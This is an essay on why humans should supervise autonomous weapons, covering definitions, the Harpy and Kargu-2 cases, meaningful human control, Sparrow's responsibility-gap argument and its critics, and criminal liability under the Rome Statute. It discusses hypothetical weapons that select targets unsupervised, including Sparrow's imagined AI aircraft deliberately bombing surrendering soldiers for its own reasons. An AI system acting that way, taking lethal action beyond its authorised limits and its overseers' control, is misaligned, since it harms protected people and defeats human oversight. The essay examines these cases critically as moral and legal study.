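# Why Humans Should Supervise Autonomous Weapons: Arguments from Responsibility, Moral Judgement and Machine Error

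## Autonomous weapons, human supervision and the three arguments for it

An autonomous weapon, once someone has activated it, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Armed forces have used such weapons for decades, mostly against missiles, radars and other equipment. States have debated for more than ten years how much control humans must keep over them. Supporters of human supervision give three main reasons: someone must be answerable for wrongful deaths, a decision to kill calls for moral judgement, and machines make mistakes that they do not reliably notice or correct.

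The Harpy, which Israel Aerospace Industries developed in the 1980s, is the usual example. It is a loitering munition, an uncrewed aircraft that waits over an area until it finds a target and then crashes into it. James Vincent described it in a 2021 article for The Verge, which Rešlová reprints in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* as teaching material on the law of war. Soldiers launch the Harpy from the ground towards a place where they expect enemy air defences. It can spend up to nine hours there scanning for air-defence radar emissions, and it drops onto any radar it finds. The long wait matters because radar crews often switch their sets off to avoid drawing fire.

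Soldiers who launch a Harpy choose the area but not the radar it attacks. The dispute over human control is about the two critical functions, selecting a target and attacking it, rather than take-off or navigation. In a 2021 statement that Rešlová also reprints, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) explained that a weapon performs these functions without a person when its surroundings trigger it by matching a "target profile", a generalised description of a type of target. The user therefore does not know exactly what the weapon will strike, or when or where. The Harpy's target profile is a pattern of radar emissions, which is the same whether the radar is parked beside a hospital or in an empty field.

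The Harpy operates without human input after launch, so humans are *out of the loop*. Adding a data link would allow two other arrangements. With a human *in the loop*, the munition would report each radar and dive only after a person approved that attack. With a human *on the loop*, it would attack without waiting for approval, while a person watched and could call it off. The person who approves, monitors or can stop the attacks is the weapon's supervisor, and is often someone other than the commander who decided to deploy it.

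*Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the US Department of Defense directive that governs American practice, has its own terms for these arrangements. A "semi-autonomous" weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. An "operator-supervised autonomous" weapon selects and engages targets by itself, but an operator can end the engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. The department defines a specific group narrowly, so that it includes a particular formation of enemy tanks but not every tank of a given model. A homing missile that a soldier fires at one formation is therefore semi-autonomous, even though nobody steers it after launch, while a munition programmed to find any radar of a certain type is autonomous.

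*Warfare* (2026), a reference entry on autonomous weapons, applies "semi-autonomous" to weapons with a human on the loop, which the US department classes as autonomous. The entry classes a sentry gun that fires at anything moving within a set area as out of the loop, even though its commander can switch it off, because the gun both selects and engages targets on its own. It adds that a human's capacity to monitor and react to such systems is far below the machine's. Whether a human is on the loop therefore depends partly on how much time they have to intervene. Someone with only half a second to press a stop button is out of the loop in practice, even if the design documents place them on it.

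### Two ways of defining autonomy

For some years the British and American governments meant different things by an autonomous weapon. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (JDP 0-30.2)*, a doctrine publication since withdrawn, set a demanding standard. Watts's *Written Evidence (AIW0014)* to Parliament quotes its description of fully autonomous weapons as machines with "the ability to understand higher-level intent", able to decide on a course of action without depending on human oversight. By that standard the Harpy and every other weapon in service are automated rather than autonomous, because none of them can understand higher-level intent.

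Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, suspect that the British definition had a political purpose. Because it described a machine that nobody has, the government could declare that it had no autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. Article 36's *The new UK joint doctrine note, definitions of autonomy, and human control* records that the ministry acknowledged that other states defined the term differently. According to Lundgren and Wood, the doctrine that replaced the withdrawn publication is less strict but still narrower than the American view.

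The American definition depends on what a weapon does after activation. A weapon is autonomous if it selects and engages targets without further intervention by an operator, however simple its workings. The department adopted this wording in 2012 and kept it in 2023, except that it dropped the word "human" before "operator", as Human Rights Watch (2023) noted. The change seems to matter little, because the directive's glossary defines an operator as a person. The ICRC and Human Rights Watch use much the same definition. The group of government experts that discusses these weapons in Geneva does too, with some additions, in a 2026 text quoted by Lundgren and Wood.

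Because the functional definition does not require intelligence, it covers weapons that have been in service for decades. Lundgren and Wood list anti-radiation missiles, missile interceptors and even landmines. (The US directive expressly excludes mines from its scope, though they fit its definition.) Lundgren and Wood consider this breadth a fault for most purposes. Read literally, the definition would also cover a trained combat dog, or a chatbot that picks out foreign internet users and sends them propaganda. They propose limiting the term to machine-based systems and then adding conditions to suit the purpose at hand.

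Lundgren and Wood have a stronger objection to definitions that require a weapon to be able to change its own rules of behaviour while in use. They argue that no state could test such a weapon adequately before fielding it, so its use would be unlawful from the start, and the definition would settle the ethical question before anyone had argued about it. That is a good reason to begin from the functional definition, which leaves open whether a given weapon needs a supervisor and keeps the focus on machines that exist. Its drawback is that an argument that is convincing about one autonomous weapon may have little force against another.

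### Weapons in use, and the Kargu-2 report

Autonomy has caused the least controversy in missile defence. The US Navy's Phalanx, a ship-mounted gun, and Israel's Iron Dome, which intercepts rockets and shells, both track incoming objects by radar. *Warfare* explains that Iron Dome uses properties such as direction and speed to determine whether an object is worth engaging. Both systems may allow for human control, but they work so fast that a human can contribute little. Their targets are objects in flight, so they seldom mistake a person for a target. The ICRC said in its 2021 statement that autonomous weapons were then mostly used under similar limits, against certain military objects, for short periods, in places without civilians, and under close human supervision. It also warned that militaries were becoming interested in using them over wider areas, for longer periods and in cities.

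The Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter that dives onto its target and explodes, belongs to this newer group. An operator can fly it by hand, or it can steer itself by machine vision. Its manufacturer, STM, advertises machine-learning software for use against targets that include vehicles and persons. The drone became famous because of one paragraph by the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which was monitoring the arms embargo on that country. The paragraph described an offensive that the UN-recognised government launched in March 2020 against the forces of Khalifa Haftar. The panel wrote that drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down retreating troops and supply convoys, and that the autonomous systems' programming let them attack without a data connection to an operator.

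Newspapers took this as the first time a machine had hunted people on its own, but the panel does not claim that. It does not say which of the weapons hit whom, and it describes the Kargu-2's programming without establishing that any attack took place with the connection cut. Its table of arms transfers lists both the Kargu-2 and a Harpy as loitering munitions. Two specialists whom Vincent interviewed read the paragraph differently. Zachary Kallenborn thought that it "heavily implies" the use of machine learning to find targets. Jack McDonald of King's College London accepted that the Kargu-2 could operate autonomously but saw no proof that it had, and he pointed out that howitzers and long-range missiles had been firing in the same battle.

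The evidence supports McDonald's caution, and better evidence may never come. As Kallenborn himself said, a Kargu-2 in autonomous mode looks exactly like one under manual control. The Turkish news outlet Anews, reporting on the Geneva talks in November 2026, noted more generally that public information does not always show how far humans were involved in individual attacks. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) add in *Stop Saying "AI"* that many details of new military systems are classified. They also distinguish software that recommends targets to human staff. Such software is not an autonomous weapon as long as a person decides on each attack, but it raises some of the same worries about supervision.

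### The rules of war and "meaningful human control"

International humanitarian law governs conduct in armed conflict, whoever started it, and it applies to autonomous weapons as it does to all other weapons. Three of its duties recur throughout the debate.

*Distinction* requires the parties to direct attacks only at combatants and military objects. It protects civilians and also soldiers who are *hors de combat* (out of the fight through surrender, wounds or capture).

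*Proportionality* forbids an attack on a lawful target if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. The law provides no formula for weighing the two.

*Precautions* are the steps an attacker must take, so far as feasible, to spare civilians, such as checking the target again or calling off an attack when circumstances change.

A radar signal may be good evidence that an object is military, which helps with distinction, but it provides no evidence of how many civilians live nearby.

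None of these rules explicitly requires a human to control each attack. The proposal to add such a requirement came from Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation that works on weapons law. It published *Killer Robots* (2013) on 23 April of that year, the day the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began in London. The paper replied to the British government. A minister had told Parliament that weapons would "always be under human control", yet a 2011 Ministry of Defence note had said that an aircraft that fires based on its own sensors was "only a small technical step" from existing drones. The ministry thought this would be lawful if the controlling system could be shown to assess the legal principles properly.

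Article 36 replied that a promise of human control meant little unless it specified how much control. Nobody expects a weapon to operate without a human setting some parameters of its mission, so even a fully autonomous weapon is under minimal human control. The organisation therefore asked for *meaningful* human control over individual attacks, with at least three elements. The operator and the planners need adequate information about the target, its surroundings and the likely effects. A human must start the attack by a positive action. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. In a later briefing for members of Parliament, Article 36 (2015) said that control must involve more than pressing a button when a computer indicates it should be pressed.

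The phrase "meaningful human control" spread quickly among diplomats, but UNIDIR, the United Nations' institute for disarmament research, observed that people were leaving out the words "over individual attacks". Without those words, it is unclear whether the human must control the weapon system, its critical functions or each attack, and these are different demands. A commander who tests a Harpy, understands it and chooses its search area carefully has some control over the weapon, but none over which radar it strikes in the seventh hour. "Meaningful human control" is best understood as the name of a standard whose content is still disputed. It requires enough human involvement to serve its purpose, and that purpose depends on the reason for involving a human.

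### The three arguments

The argument from responsibility starts from the claim that someone should be answerable for any wrongful killing with a weapon. If a machine selected the victim, there may be no human who intended or could have foreseen the death, and the machine cannot be held responsible. A human should therefore keep enough control over attacks to be fairly held responsible for them.

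The argument from moral judgement is that, because killing a person is a grave act, whoever decides to do it should be able to understand what it means and weigh the reasons for and against. Machines cannot do this, so they should not make the decision, even when the target is lawful.

The argument from machine error is more practical than the other two. Weapons that recognise targets using sensors and software will sometimes attack the wrong thing, and they do not reliably detect or correct the mistake. A human supervisor may catch some of these errors in time.

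The legal scholar Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini derive a role for the human from each of the three arguments. As an *accountability attractor*, the human makes sure the conditions for criminal responsibility are met if an attack breaks the law. As a *moral agency enactor*, the human ensures that decisions about people's lives come from a moral agent, a requirement they base on respect for human dignity. As a *fail-safe actor*, the human prevents a malfunctioning weapon from striking civilians or doing them excessive harm. In their view, control is meaningful only if it secures all three roles, and they propose levels of control for different weapons and settings.

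A person can fill one of these roles without filling the others, though the roles are easy to confuse because one careful officer at a screen might fill them all. An officer who signs for every attack without time to examine it may be held accountable but catch no errors. An engineer who halts a faulty weapon acts as a fail-safe without deciding whether anyone should live or die.

The arguments also differ in how much they depend on the state of technology. Writers usually present the arguments from responsibility and moral judgement as matters of principle. On this view, a weapon that almost never erred would still leave nobody answerable for the rare wrongful death, and would still kill without anyone having judged that this person should die. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, made a similar distinction in a 2013 report that Rešlová excerpts.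 According to Heyns, some critics held that robots could never meet the requirements of the law, and that even if they could, they should not, as a matter of principle, have the power to decide who lives.

Better machines could refute the argument from error. Heyns reported that defenders of autonomous weapons compare them with the soldiers who would otherwise make the decisions, whose record "is not always a very high standard", and do not claim that the weapons must be faultless. He added that there might even be an obligation to use the machines if they came to obey the law more reliably than soldiers do.

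## The argument that no one would be morally responsible

The argument from responsibility grew out of a puzzle about machines that learn. When an ordinary machine does harm, people usually blame the manufacturer if it failed to work as specified, or the user for misusing a machine that worked. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias pointed out that this division no longer works once a machine keeps changing its own rules of behaviour in response to what it encounters in use, because neither its makers nor its users can then predict or control what it does. Oimann and Tollon's *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* (2025) quotes his conclusion that for a growing class of machine actions it would be unjust to blame anyone, because "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions" to take responsibility for them.

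Matthias called these cases the responsibility gap. A responsibility gap is a wrongful harm for which it seems that someone should be responsible, although it would be unfair to hold anyone responsible. The term does not cover harms such as a death by lightning, because nobody feels that someone should be responsible for them.

### Sparrow's argument

Three years later the Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow made the argument that has shaped the debate about autonomous weapons. In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an aircraft, controlled by a sophisticated artificial intelligence, that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly signalled their surrender. Sparrow stipulates that nothing has malfunctioned. The aircraft fully understood the situation and had reasons for the attack. Perhaps guarding prisoners would have been too great a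 military burden, or the bombing would frighten other enemy troops, or the aircraft wanted revenge for robot comrades. A human pilot who did this would be charged with a war crime, and Sparrow asks who should be tried when there is no human pilot.

His argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. A war is just only if it is possible to hold someone responsible for the deaths in it, so a weapon that typically makes this impossible is wrong to use.
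2. The people who designed or programmed a sufficiently autonomous weapon are not responsible for what it chooses to do.
3. The officer who ordered its use is not responsible either.
4. The weapon itself cannot be responsible.
5. Therefore no one is responsible for the deaths that such a weapon wrongly causes, and it is wrong to use it.

Sparrow rests the first premise partly on respect, an idea he later developed into a separate argument. He thinks the least we owe our enemies is that someone should answer for the decision to kill them, and that their relatives are entitled to know who that was and why. His other reason is practical, since nobody can prosecute a war crime without identifying who is responsible for it. He objects to any weapon whose nature makes it *typically* impossible to find someone responsible for the deaths it causes, but he does not demand a culprit for every death,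 since accidents happen in war. He suspects that anti-personnel mines are such a weapon.

Sparrow accepts that careless designers are to blame. But careful designers may have warned the buyer that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong target, and the buyer then takes on the risk. A weapon that learns may also make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged, and blaming the programmers for these would be like blaming parents for what their adult children do.

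Armed forces prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible, as they do when an artillery shell lands off target. Sparrow agrees that this would be fair if "autonomous" meant only "not fully predictable". He thinks it must mean more, because armed forces expect smart weapons to be more reliable than dumb ones. Autonomous weapons differ from other weapons in that they choose their own targets. The officer's orders influence the choice without determining it, and the more the weapon really chooses, the less fair it is to blame the officer.

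The remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. Being responsible means being a fit object of punishment, and Sparrow assumes that only something that can suffer can be punished. We could dock a robot's wages or destroy it, but this would not count as punishment unless its suffering moved us as a person's does. A machine that could suffer in that way would be a moral person, so sending it to war in place of a soldier would still put a person at risk. Daniel Tigard has since proposed sanctioning a machine by restricting its uses or rewriting its code. These are sensible ways to correct a machine, but they do not give a victim's family anyone to blame.

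Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers. A child soldier makes choices that no commander fully controls, but does not understand them well enough to deserve punishment. Sparrow expects the same to be true of autonomous weapons for the foreseeable future. Armies could blame the commanding officer anyway, but they would then sometimes punish officers for things outside their control. Using the weapons is therefore unfair either to the people they kill, if no one is held responsible, or to the officer who is blamed.

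Sparrow's argument is about machines that form and revise something like beliefs and values of their own. This is a more demanding notion of autonomy than the functional definition that the US Department of Defense and the ICRC use. The Harpy meets their definition, but Sparrow wrote that "fire and forget" weapons raise no ethical questions beyond those of other long-range weapons.

### Why Sparrow expected human approval to disappear

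Sparrow grants that requiring a person to approve each attack would avoid the problem in the short to medium term, but he expects military pressure to erode this requirement. Especially in air combat, the time available for a decision may shrink below what a human needs. An enemy can also jam or destroy the radio link to a human overseer. Once one state fields weapons that operate without oversight, all the others will have a strong incentive to follow.

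The prediction about tempo fits missile defence and perhaps dogfights, but it does not fit Sparrow's own example well. Soldiers who have surrendered pose no immediate threat, so there is time for the aircraft to request a human decision. A jammed communications link would explain the absence of a human better than speed does, but a designer could make the weapon hold its fire when the link is jammed. Military pressure may still lead states to remove humans from the loop, but a prediction about what states will do does not show that they could not keep a human there.

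Sparrow's other point about oversight is harder to answer. A human who approves every attack may depend so heavily on a machine's judgement that it is again unclear who is responsible. Designers were already working on cockpit displays in which a computer interprets radar data and shows the pilot icons for friend or foe. If the computer labels an airliner as a bomber and the pilot shoots it down, it is unclear how far we can blame the pilot.

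### Hard cases and the problem of many hands

Many wrongful killings with an autonomous weapon would leave no responsibility gap. If an engineer programs a weapon to hunt civilians, or an officer sends it to carry out an unlawful attack, that person has used it as a tool for a crime. Philosophers call these easy cases. In a hard case, the weapon kills someone wrongly although nobody meant harm or was careless. Only hard cases can leave a responsibility gap, and how common hard cases would be depends on how much care we expect of the people involved.

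A responsibility gap also differs from what philosophers call the problem of many hands. Dozens of engineers, officials and officers contribute to any modern weapon, and after a disaster it may be hard to say who did what, or fair to blame the organisation but not any one member. Even then, we can blame the group. Matthias's problem would arise even if one person had designed, built and launched the weapon alone. Nor do people become less responsible because many share the responsibility, since there is no fixed amount of it to divide. Better records can help to establish who did what, but they cannot close a gap, because we could have a complete log of every computation and still not know whom it is fair to blame.

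### Whether the weapon decides anything

In *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong*, the philosopher Michael Robillard denies that Sparrow's middle ground exists. He argues that a weapon either is an agent in the morally relevant sense or is not. If it is, it bears responsibility in proportion to its autonomy, and it may also have rights, so switching it off could wrong it. If it is not, responsibility falls on the people in the causal chain, according to what they knew or should have known and whether they could have acted differently. If none of them could have foreseen the harm, it was an accident, like any other unforeseeable equipment failure.

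Robillard thinks the weapon makes no decision of its own. He regards it as a set of human decision procedures, and sees no moral difference between having software carry them out and having an office full of workers do so. He worries that talk of a responsibility gap gives designers and commanders an excuse not to examine their own conduct.

Child soldiers are the natural counterexample to his dichotomy, since they are agents but not fully responsible ones. However, they may not help Sparrow much. In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2016) accept that sometimes no one is fully responsible for what a near-agent does. No one was fully responsible when two ten-year-old boys murdered the toddler James Bulger in 1993, presuming that the boys' parents could not have foreseen it. It is different when an adult supplies the weapon. Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted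 and armed children in central Africa, is responsible for the killings those children carried out. Simpson and Müller compare him to someone who gives a learner driver the keys and then fails to supervise. The learner's partial competence does not excuse anyone, because it is negligent to entrust a dangerous task to someone not competent to do it.

I think Robillard is right about existing machines, and this seriously weakens Sparrow's argument. Sparrow excused the officer because the weapon's own choice came between the order and the death. If the weapon makes no choice, the only remaining reason to excuse the officer is that the weapon is unpredictable, and Sparrow concedes that an unpredictable weapon may be similar enough to artillery for the officer to remain responsible. His argument then applies only to future machines, while Matthias's worry about prediction and control applies to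 machines that people can build now.

### Whether taking the risk is enough

Other critics argue that the officer who deploys an unpredictable weapon is responsible for what it does. In 2017, Sebastian Köhler, Neil Roughley and Hanno Sauer defended a broad form of this view, in which people are answerable for a harm if they exposed others to the risk of it or made even a small causal contribution to it. On this view, unpredictability does not excuse the officer, because anyone who releases a machine they know they cannot predict is knowingly risking other people's lives.

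Johannes Himmelreich's *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019) focuses on the claim that commanders lack control. He proposes that the relevant kind of control is *robust tracking control*, which roughly means that, across a range of circumstances, the harm occurs if the commander gives the order and does not occur if she withholds it. She need not know each step in between, just as an officer need not know exactly how a platoon will carry out an order. If a weapon behaves probabilistically, she still controls whether civilians are exposed to a risk of death, although she cannot control whether a particular civilian dies.

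This is convincing when the weapon errs often or in familiar ways, but less convincing when the error is rare and unexpected. If a weapon kills a civilian on one mission in ten thousand, the order to use it determines whether civilians face a small risk, but the same order would almost never lead to a death.

Susanne Burri responds that commanders should release an autonomous weapon only where they already know that lethal force is permissible against whatever it will attack. In a stretch of sea that contains only enemy warships, for example, the weapon has no wrongful target to attack. But lethal force can stop being permissible after launch. The soldiers in Sparrow's column were lawful targets until they put down their weapons. Burri's condition is therefore easiest to meet when missions are short and the targets are objects rather than people.

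### Deaths for which no one is to blame

Simpson and Müller call Sparrow's argument the most important one against autonomous weapons, but they challenge its first premise. They use the example of a bridge, which engineers must build to a required standard of reliability that Simpson and Müller call the *tolerance level*. This standard covers how long the bridge must last, how much weight it must carry and how strong an earthquake it must withstand. If the bridge collapses because an engineer put too much sand in the concrete, or because a driver took a seven-ton lorry over a bridge marked for five tons, that person is to blame. But if it collapses after rain of a kind that comes once in 300 years, and building a stronger bridge would have wasted money needed elsewhere, no one is at fault for the resulting deaths.

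Autonomous weapons would have a tolerance level too. Public authorities would set it, engineers would build to it, and commanders would use the weapon within its stated limits. Anyone who failed in these duties would be to blame for the resulting deaths. But if the tolerance level allowed a weapon to attack one non-combatant for every hundred combatants, and everyone did their job, nobody would be to blame for the non-combatants it killed, although their deaths would be tragic and would infringe their rights. Simpson and Müller accept this "blameworthiness gap". Someone may still be responsible in a weaker sense. The maker of a malaria drug, for example, may owe compensation to the few patients it causes to hallucinate, even if selling the drug was not wrong.

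Civilians might object that they never agreed to be the one in a hundred. Simpson and Müller take this objection seriously because they deny that a lower death toll is enough to justify putting people at risk. In an example they borrow from the philosopher James Lenman, 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, so we should expect 40 deaths. One policy would cut everyone's risk to 1 in a million, leaving 20 expected deaths. Another would cut it to 1 in 19 million for 19 million people but raise it to 1 in 100,000 for the remaining million, leaving 11 expected deaths. The second policy is objectionable, despite the lower expected toll, because it endangers a minority for the benefit of everyone else.

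An autonomous weapon would resemble that policy if it protected one side's soldiers by endangering the other side's civilians. Simpson and Müller therefore require that the civilians face less risk than they would from an all-human army, and that this risk be as low as the technology allows. If both conditions hold, everyone is safer than before, though the soldiers gain more than the civilians.

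On Simpson and Müller's scheme, if everyone meets the standard, nobody is to blame for any wrongful killing by the weapon. Sparrow accepts that accidents happen, but he treats deaths without a culprit as exceptions, so he cannot accept this result. Simpson and Müller have replaced a demand for blame with a demand for fair risk, and they call whether autonomous weapons would reduce the risk a deep and difficult question. The argument from responsibility therefore relies on the evidence about machine error.

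### Responsibility for deploying and for killing

Defenders of the responsibility gap reply that most of these critics show that people are responsible for designing, approving or deploying a weapon, but the original question was who is responsible for a particular killing. A rifle's manufacturer is responsible for its safety, but the soldier who fires it is still responsible for the shot.

Suppose a commander launches a well-tested weapon over fields she has good reason to believe are empty, and it mistakes a farmer's tractor for an armoured vehicle and attacks it. She can answer for the launch, and may be able to justify it, but nobody decided to attack the farmer.

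The distinction is real, but it is older than autonomous weapons. An artillery officer does not choose which bystander a stray shell kills, yet Sparrow still holds the officer responsible for the death. To treat the tractor case differently, he needs a relevant difference between the shell and the autonomous weapon. One candidate is that the weapon chose the farmer, but Robillard denies that it did. The other is that the commander could predict the weapon's behaviour less well than a gunner can predict a shell's. That will be true of only some weapons, and it depends on the limits that commanders set before launch.

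### Joint responsibility and the extended will

Recent work has focused on those limits and the people who set them. Miller (2025) argues that politicians and commanders are morally responsible for the unjust harm a weapon causes if they deployed it when they knew, or should have known, that it was unpredictable. Designers, manufacturers and operators who had the same information share that responsibility.

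Miller understands collective responsibility as *joint* responsibility, which belongs to the individuals involved rather than to a separate group mind. People act jointly when each intentionally does their part, believing that together they will achieve an end that each has only because the others have it too. In his example, a soldier reports a man who seems to be burying a bomb, analysts confirm it from drone video, a commander gives the order and an operator fires. Each is individually responsible for their own contribution and jointly responsible with the others for the man's death.

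Replacing the analyst and the operator with software removes two of the people who share this responsibility. Miller thinks institutions can make up for the loss by redesigning roles. If planners give a named officer the duty of checking a weapon's limits before each mission, that officer is responsible if the check is not done. This can make a hard case easy, because skipping the check is now careless, whereas before nobody had a duty to do it. But it works only if the officer can perform the duty. Giving officers a duty to prevent what they could not have foreseen would be unfair to them in the way Sparrow describes.

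Miller doubts that there is a moral gap but still wants to prohibit weapons with a human out of the loop. His main reason, which belongs to the argument from moral judgement, is that machines cannot recognise or act on moral reasons. He also finds it hard to see why anyone would design a weapon without a human override when they could include one.

Wood (2026) disagrees about the prohibition. He argues that a weapon out of human reach after launch can still extend the will of the person who launched it. Commanders can limit its range, explosive charge, area and time of operation, and specify what its sensors must detect before it attacks. He imagines an anti-tank weapon that can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers. A responsible commander keeps it away from building sites, or uses it at night when farmers have gone home. If it hits a bulldozer anyway, she controlled the weapon but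 not every consequence of using it, like a soldier who throws a grenade into a building from which enemies are firing, knowing that civilians may be inside.

Wood contrasts such weapons with "will-offloading" systems. His main example is software that recommends targets to human staff. If they simply defer to it, they may decide very little even though they approve every attack. A commander who carefully limits an autonomous weapon may therefore be more truly the author of its attacks than an officer in the loop who accepts whatever the software recommends. If Wood is right, adding a human approval step does not necessarily close a responsibility gap.

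His argument assumes competent users who are trying to obey the law, and it excludes weapons that go on learning in the field. The last exclusion matters because those are the machines Matthias described. Miller likewise thinks unpredictability is tolerable when, among other things, a weapon cannot learn during its mission, has little firepower and a short range, and operates far from civilians. Neither shows that someone can fairly be held responsible for a weapon without such limits.

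### The wish to punish someone

People may want someone to suffer for a death even when no one deserves blame. John Danaher calls this mismatch a *retribution gap*. He argued in 2016, using psychological evidence, that humans are innately inclined to look for someone to punish after a morally harmful outcome, and that the spread of robots will produce more harms for which there is no one who can appropriately be punished. Compensation does not meet this need, since a family paid by the state may still feel that nobody has been held responsible for the killing.

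Some philosophers reply that the wish for a culprit is misguided and that people should see such deaths as accidents. They may be right, but people will still want a culprit and may settle for the nearest officer, whether or not she could have prevented the death. The retribution gap is therefore a reason to settle who is responsible before a weapon goes into use, but it is not evidence that anyone is responsible or that a gap in moral responsibility exists.

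Oimann and Tollon trace much of the disagreement to an older dispute about what responsibility is. On one view, facts such as control and knowledge determine whether a person *is* responsible, and blame is appropriate only when it matches those facts. The other view comes from the philosopher Peter Strawson, who argued in 1962 that our practices of *holding* people responsible, through attitudes such as resentment, come first. All the writers they found who believe in a responsibility gap, including Sparrow, take the first view. Those who deny the gap are divided between the two.

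This helps to explain why some writers think society could close the gap by changing its practices. But small children would not become responsible if most people began to blame them as they blame adults. Followers of Strawson usually add that blame must be fitting, and it is hard to see how it could be fitting to blame an officer for a death she had taken every reasonable step to prevent.

### The version that survives

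Sparrow's original argument depends on a machine that makes real choices without being a moral person, and there is little reason to think that current weapons make such choices. A narrower argument, closer to Matthias's, does not need such a machine to conclude that nobody should deploy a weapon unless some person or group understands it well enough, and has limited its use tightly enough, to be fairly held responsible for the wrongful deaths it may cause.

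This rules out weapons that rewrite their own targeting rules during a mission. It also counts against a weapon that searches a city for hours if its users cannot say what it is likely to attack. A Harpy that searches a small area of open sea for enemy radar could be acceptable. The narrower argument requires a supervisor only where limits set in advance leave too much uncertain, and that supervisor must have enough information and time to affect the outcome.

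Some deaths would still be nobody's fault, because everyone had taken proper care and no one could have foreseen the error. Artillery and faulty aircraft already cause such deaths. To condemn autonomous weapons on that ground alone, one would have to show that killing a person wrongs them if no human decided on that particular death, even when others took every reasonable care to avoid it.

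## Who is legally accountable for an unlawful attack

Legal accountability means being answerable to an institution, such as a court or a chain of command, that can impose sanctions. It does not always coincide with moral blame. A court may be unable to punish an officer who deserves blame, and a state may owe compensation for a death that was not the fault of any one person. Several branches of law provide for accountability under different conditions, which an invented case can illustrate.

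A commander launches a loitering munition to search ten kilometres of road for enemy armoured vehicles. Her intelligence officers have told her the civilians have left. An hour later a school bus comes along the road. The munition's software matches the bus to the target profile, and the munition destroys it, killing the driver and twenty children. The commander did not know the bus was there, and no human saw it before the strike.

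The legal scholar Marta Bo reported in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) that nobody had yet prosecuted a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or any other AI-enabled targeting system. Meanwhile, the weapons are entering service. JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026) gives the example of the Bullfrog, which automatically aims firearms at drones and which the US Marine Corps selected in July 2026.

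### Intent, knowledge and recklessness

The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes it a war crime to intentionally direct attacks against civilians. Under Article 30, the accused must have acted with "intent and knowledge", unless the Statute provides otherwise. A person intends a consequence if she means to cause it or is aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events".

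The commander did not mean to kill anyone on the bus, so a prosecutor would have to show that she was aware people on it would die. The court's standard for how sure she must have been has changed, as Greipl (2023) recounts in *Data-driven Learning Systems and the Commission of International Crimes*. In 2007, pre-trial judges in the case of Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese militia leader, held that seeing a risk and accepting it could be enough. Continental lawyers call this *dolus eventualis*, and its nearest equivalent in English-speaking countries is recklessness. Two years later, in the case of Jean-Pierre Bemba, other judges rejected that reading and required "virtual certainty". The appeal judges in Lubanga's case later endorsed the stricter standard, which is now the court's leading view.

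Under this standard the outcome depends on what the commander knew about the risk. If she launched believing there was a one in ten chance of civilian traffic, the ICC would probably acquit her, because she was not virtually certain that civilians would die. Even if she had known from the school timetable that a bus would pass, she might not have been sure that the software would mistake it for an armoured vehicle. If the possibility of a bus never occurred to her, she was at most negligent, because recklessness requires awareness of the risk.

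Bo defended a broader reading in *Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap in light of the Mens Rea* (2021). She argued that if the war crime of attacking civilians covered recklessness, it would better capture the wrong done by someone who knowingly accepts the risk that an AI-assisted attack will kill civilians. But she conceded that even this lower standard would not be met in most cases where humans and machines work together, because working with such systems changes what people can perceive and understand (the commander who never thought of a bus is an extreme example).

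Lowering the standard to recklessness also calls for caution, because judges would have to decide after the event how much risk was too much. Under the rule of proportionality, a commander who shells an enemy headquarters in a town may be acting lawfully even though she knows she is endangering civilians nearby. Recklessness can therefore only mean taking a risk that the circumstances do not justify. Criminal courts apply this test in ordinary manslaughter cases, but they have far less experience of applying it to decisions made in combat.

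National courts, as well as the ICC, could try the commander. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty on the protection of war victims, covers attacks made "wilfully", which includes recklessness according to the ICRC's commentary. National courts that apply the Protocol could therefore convict in cases where the ICC would not. Some countries' military law also covers negligence. The American military code, for example, includes dereliction of duty and negligent homicide.

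Another difficulty is that the commander did not aim at civilians. The attack looks more like an indiscriminate one, which strikes military and civilian objects without distinction. In *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), Bo points out that humanitarian law prohibits such attacks but that neither the Protocol nor the Rome Statute defines a separate war crime for failing to distinguish. International judges have filled this gap by treating indiscriminate attacks as attacks on civilians, even though an indiscriminate attack involves a lack of aim rather than an intention to hit civilians.

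Prosecutors might instead pursue the programmer who trained the software, but she would be even harder to convict. She may have finished her work years before the war began, and prosecutors would have to connect that work to the armed conflict, prove that it caused the deaths, and show that she had the required state of mind.

### Command responsibility

Article 28 of the Statute can make the commander responsible for crimes she did not intend. It applies if forces under her effective command and control committed the crimes, she knew or "should have known" about them, and she failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures within her power to prevent or punish them. If the munition counted as one of her forces, the court could ask whether she should have foreseen that it might attack a bus.

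Buchan and Tsagourias (2020), in *Autonomous cyber weapons and command responsibility*, argue that an autonomous weapon can count as a subordinate. A commander can direct it, withdraw or replace it, and limit its area, targets and time of operation, much as she can with soldiers. Spadaro (2023), in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, replies that she can do this with every weapon in the arsenal, and nobody thinks a howitzer is her subordinate. The doctrine of command responsibility concerns relations between people. When ICC judges assess whether a commander had effective control, they consider factors such as her power to promote, discipline and investigate her troops. Article 28 of the Rome Statute may also require her to punish subordinates or hand them over to a prosecutor, and she can do neither with a munition, though she can reprogram it.

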